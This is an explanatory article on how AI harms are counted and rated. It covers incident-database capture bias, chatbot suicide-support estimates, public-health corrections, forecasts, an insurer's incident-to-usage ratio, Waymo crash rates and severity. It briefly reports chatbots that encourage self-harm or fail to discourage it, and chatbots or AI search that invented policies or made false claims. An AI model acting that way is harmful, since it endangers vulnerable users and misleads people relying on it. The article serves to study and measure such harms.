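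Small changes in the share of incidents that pass each stage can change the count a lot, because the shares multiply. If 70% of incidents pass each stage, about 12% reach the database. If 75% pass each stage, about 18% do, and the count rises by 51% with no additional harm, which is nearly as large as the actual increase between 2024 and 2025.

The capture stage also depends on few people. When the researchers wrote, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most submit articles they happen to come across, and only some actively search for them.

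### One harm with its own denominator

The same researchers recommend choosing one narrowly defined harm and estimating harm and exposure separately. Their worked example covers conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The harm is a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

A search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The researchers estimated from usage data that conversations with a harmful response rose by a factor of only about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while relevant conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million. The share with a harmful response therefore fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers call this trajectory "mitigating", meaning that exposure grows while each use becomes less harmful, although the number of harmful conversations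 still rose by about 1.6 million.

These estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's data. The company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and published how often its models responded badly in challenging test conversations. The researchers applied both figures to all chatbots. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's own test results, and real conversations may be easier or harder than the test.

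The researchers also simulated the effect of errors in their estimates. About 59% of the simulations came out as mitigating and 10% as "escalating", where harm per use rises as well. The rest were too close to classify as either. The method gave no usable answer for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their failed attempts.

### Corrections borrowed from public health

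Health agencies have long had to work with late and incomplete case counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt their methods to the AI Incident Database. (McGregor, who started the database, is a co-author of both this paper and the classification framework.)

Their model makes three corrections to the monthly counts, the first of which is for reporting delay. If 60% of a month's incidents normally become public within three months, then 30 reports after three months imply about 50 incidents. This works only while delays follow a stable pattern, which a search through old local news, like the one in Kosovo, disrupts.

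The exposure correction divides incidents by a measure of use. For self-driving cars, the researchers used the miles that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nobody keeps such a record for deepfakes, so the researchers counted the stars GitHub users had given eight popular deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every two years. Stars measure a tool's popularity with programmers, which may be only weakly related to the number of fakes people make.

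To correct for public attention, the model includes worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". The deepfake version has roughly this form:

ln(expected incidents) = ln(exposure) + a + b × search interest

The model estimates a and b from the data, and the gap between actual and expected incidents serves as the signal of underlying risk. But having more deepfakes around also leads people to search for them more, so the correction can remove part of a real increase.

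The last step sorts months into six phases, like the stages of an epidemic: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. The software searches the series for hidden states or sudden breaks, and a set of rules assigns each month a phase based on its level and trend.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the results, because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days. The database did badly. Its monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the official collisions, where 1 would be a perfect match. The phases inferred from the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. In 54% of months the database had no incident at all, although California recorded at least one collision every month. (The paper counts 85 months between January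 2019 and February 2025, but there are only 74, so the exact percentages may be off.)

The database's incidents per mile driven fell over time, but chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time. The rules put self-driving cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a falling rate. Abraham and colleagues attribute the phase to the growing number of cars, but their definition requires incidents to grow faster than deployment.

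The deepfake model shows a break in March 2022, after which risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. The result held when the researchers varied the settings, but no official record exists to check it against. The full set of rules labeled the recent period "endemic and mitigated". The researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because nothing had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. That change may well be right, but it was their judgment rather than a result of the model.

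Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model can't determine phases by itself and that expert panels should do so with its help. To demonstrate, they read the database's reports on self-driving cars and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit in 2023. Their reading is sensible, but they had also analyzed the official data, so it doesn't show that an independent panel would reach the same conclusions without that data.

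### Forecasting the count

Forecasts of the database's total share the total's weakness. Participants in a forecasting hackathon fitted a Poisson model to the yearly counts and predicted that recorded incidents would be 6 to 11 times as high by 2030. Over five years, that means growth of 43% to 62% a year, a range that includes the 55% rise in 2025.

They tested the method by hiding the data for 2022 to 2024 and predicting those years from earlier ones. The model did not always beat a simple baseline that extended the recent average, though it did much better in 2024, when the count jumped. They then used the errors to set the width of the forecast's 90% range. Three years is very little data for that, and the range has not yet been tested on years that weren't used to set it.

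The model also assumes that growth continues, which requires people to do the editing, so the forecast could fail just because nobody hires more editors. Six to eleven times 362 is roughly 2,200 to 4,000 entries a year, but Atherton listed 148 new entries from May to July 2026, a pace of about 600 a year.

### The incident-to-usage ratio

Insurers need a rate more than most, because they have to set a price for each customer's risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, wanted an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the analysis, has a commercial interest in showing that insurers can cover AI. The ratio is

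incident-to-usage ratio = incident index ÷ usage index

Each index is an average of several data series, with each series set to 1 in 2023. The incident index has four parts:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's disclosures, such as content it took action on and reports it made to the US center for missing and exploited children;
- Anthropic's disclosures, including the number of accounts it banned;
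- lawsuits that involve generative or frontier AI.

The usage index combines ChatGPT's weekly users, ChatGPT's daily messages, Gemini's monthly users, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Company spending counts double.

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level. A lower ratio means fewer recorded incidents per unit of use. It does not give the probability that a given task will go wrong, because neither index has a natural unit.

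Trout and colleagues checked whether any one series was responsible for the fall. With any single series removed, the 2025 ratio was between 11.2% and 30.9% of its starting level. With two removed, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left only the two companies' disclosures in the incident index, which rose to about 146 times its 2023 level. The researchers attribute this rise to missing 2023 data.

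Some of the published test results don't fit the stated method. Four series with an average of 3.77 add up to about 15.1, so no three of them can average more than about 5.0, but the reported average without the AI Incident Database is 5.94. The usage index has a similar problem. The way the researchers handled series with no 2023 value may explain this, but the description isn't detailed enough to tell.

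The same appendix reports a less favorable result for OpenAI, the only company for which the researchers could compare incidents and usage directly. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by only 12.5%, compared with an average of about 56% a year for the combined ratio. Neither figure is a clean measure of harm, because a company that gets better at catching abuse bans more accounts, which raises the incident index even if users are safer.

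The biggest difficulty is capture, the probability that an incident gets recorded. Dividing recorded incidents by use gives the risk per use multiplied by that probability. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the period while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold. A small editorial team could not have processed 25 times as many entries even if that many incidents had occurred. If overall capture fell by half, the true rate fell by about 61% instead of the measured 80%. If capture fell by 80%, the true rate did not fall. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting of media-covered incidents has grown, and they call their conclusion directional, not definitive.

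The ratio shows that use grew much faster than the number of publicly recorded problems, so rising counts don't prove that AI is becoming more dangerous per use. But the ratio is not good evidence that AI became five times safer.

### Robotaxis and a denominator in miles

Driverless taxis are one of the few AI systems with a reliable measure of exposure. By September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Waymo* page listed 19 incidents, seven of which entered the database between May and July. This increase alone doesn't show that the cars had become more dangerous, because incident counts don't account for exposure.

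The database contains many kinds of event besides crashes. Of the seven recent entries, only one describes a collision that injured someone, a cyclist in San Francisco. In five others, a robotaxi obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, drove onto light-rail tracks, entered a flooded road, caught fire after running over a firework, or sat immobilized while vandals smashed it with a passenger inside. The seventh entry is a single incident covering 13 robotaxis that drove into closed freeway construction zones over five weeks.

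Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less common, but that figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

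Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. The crashes come from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, the data are available to download, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. Some choices still matter:

- The human figure excludes freeways, so the comparison says little about driving there.
- It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too.
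- It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%.
- It adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.
- It compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

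The human rate would have to be overstated by a factor of 5.6 for Waymo's cars to be no safer than people on this measure. None of these choices seems likely to produce an error that large.

The comparison also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Cause Emergency Disruptions and Traffic Chaos* (2026) is a single entry that covers accidents, traffic jams during major events, and emergency call-outs for passengers who had fallen asleep or become ill. A car that blocks an ambulance could contribute to a death without adding to the injury-crash rate.

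Waymo's data also allow a rough estimate that its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about half over time. An example on its site uses an earlier total of 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current figures imply about 80 in 271.3 million miles, so the later 200 million miles had about 46, or 0.23 per million. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the mix of cities and some definitions may have changed. Still, by this measure, Waymo's cars were probably getting safer per mile while the database was quickly gaining Waymo entries.

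The same data give a rough idea of what share of incidents the database records. At 0.67 per million miles, Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes. Only three of the 19 database entries describe a collision that hit or hurt a person, which is less than 2% of those crashes. The database probably recorded a larger share of the crashes that belonged in it, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half were front-to-rear collisions, and in some of those another driver may have run into a robotaxi. Even so, the database clearly misses most injury crashes in an industry that reporters follow closely. It presumably misses an even larger share of the mistakes agents make inside private companies.

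### Why severity needs its own measure

A correct rate would still count a scraped bumper and a death as one incident each. In the chatbot example, the number of entries was a poor measure of the amount of harm. The two entries for 2024 covered two people, but the 12 matching entries for 2025 included broad reports about whole platforms, and the researchers estimated that those 12 covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations.

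More seriously, the chance of a disaster can rise without changing the count. Suppose a type of AI system causes 300 small incidents a year that cost $10,000 each, and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected yearly loss is $3 million from the small incidents and $10 million from the disaster. If the chance of the disaster rises to 1%, the total expected loss rises from $13 million to $103 million, but the database would most likely still show 300 incidents. Even at the higher risk, the chance of ten years passing without the disaster is about 90%.

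A clean record gives limited reassurance about rare events. If something has never happened in n miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n per mile, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, if some type of catastrophic crash has not happened in Waymo's 271 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as about three per 271 million miles.

Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are becoming more costly, even as incidents per use appear to fall. Their first example is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that it said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were filing wrongful-death suits. Trout and colleagues chose these cases because they stand out, so the cases can't show how much more likely large losses have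 become. Still, losses plausibly grow when people trust AI with more important work.

Very large losses could be more likely because many businesses depend on the same few AI companies. Three providers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one model could therefore affect thousands of businesses on the same day, and a database might record the event as one incident.

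Anesthesia is an example of tracking severity separately. Starting in the 1980s, American anesthesiologists pooled insurance claims and studied what had gone wrong. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. This share could have fallen just because more patients were claiming for minor injuries, but deaths per patient also fell, from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.
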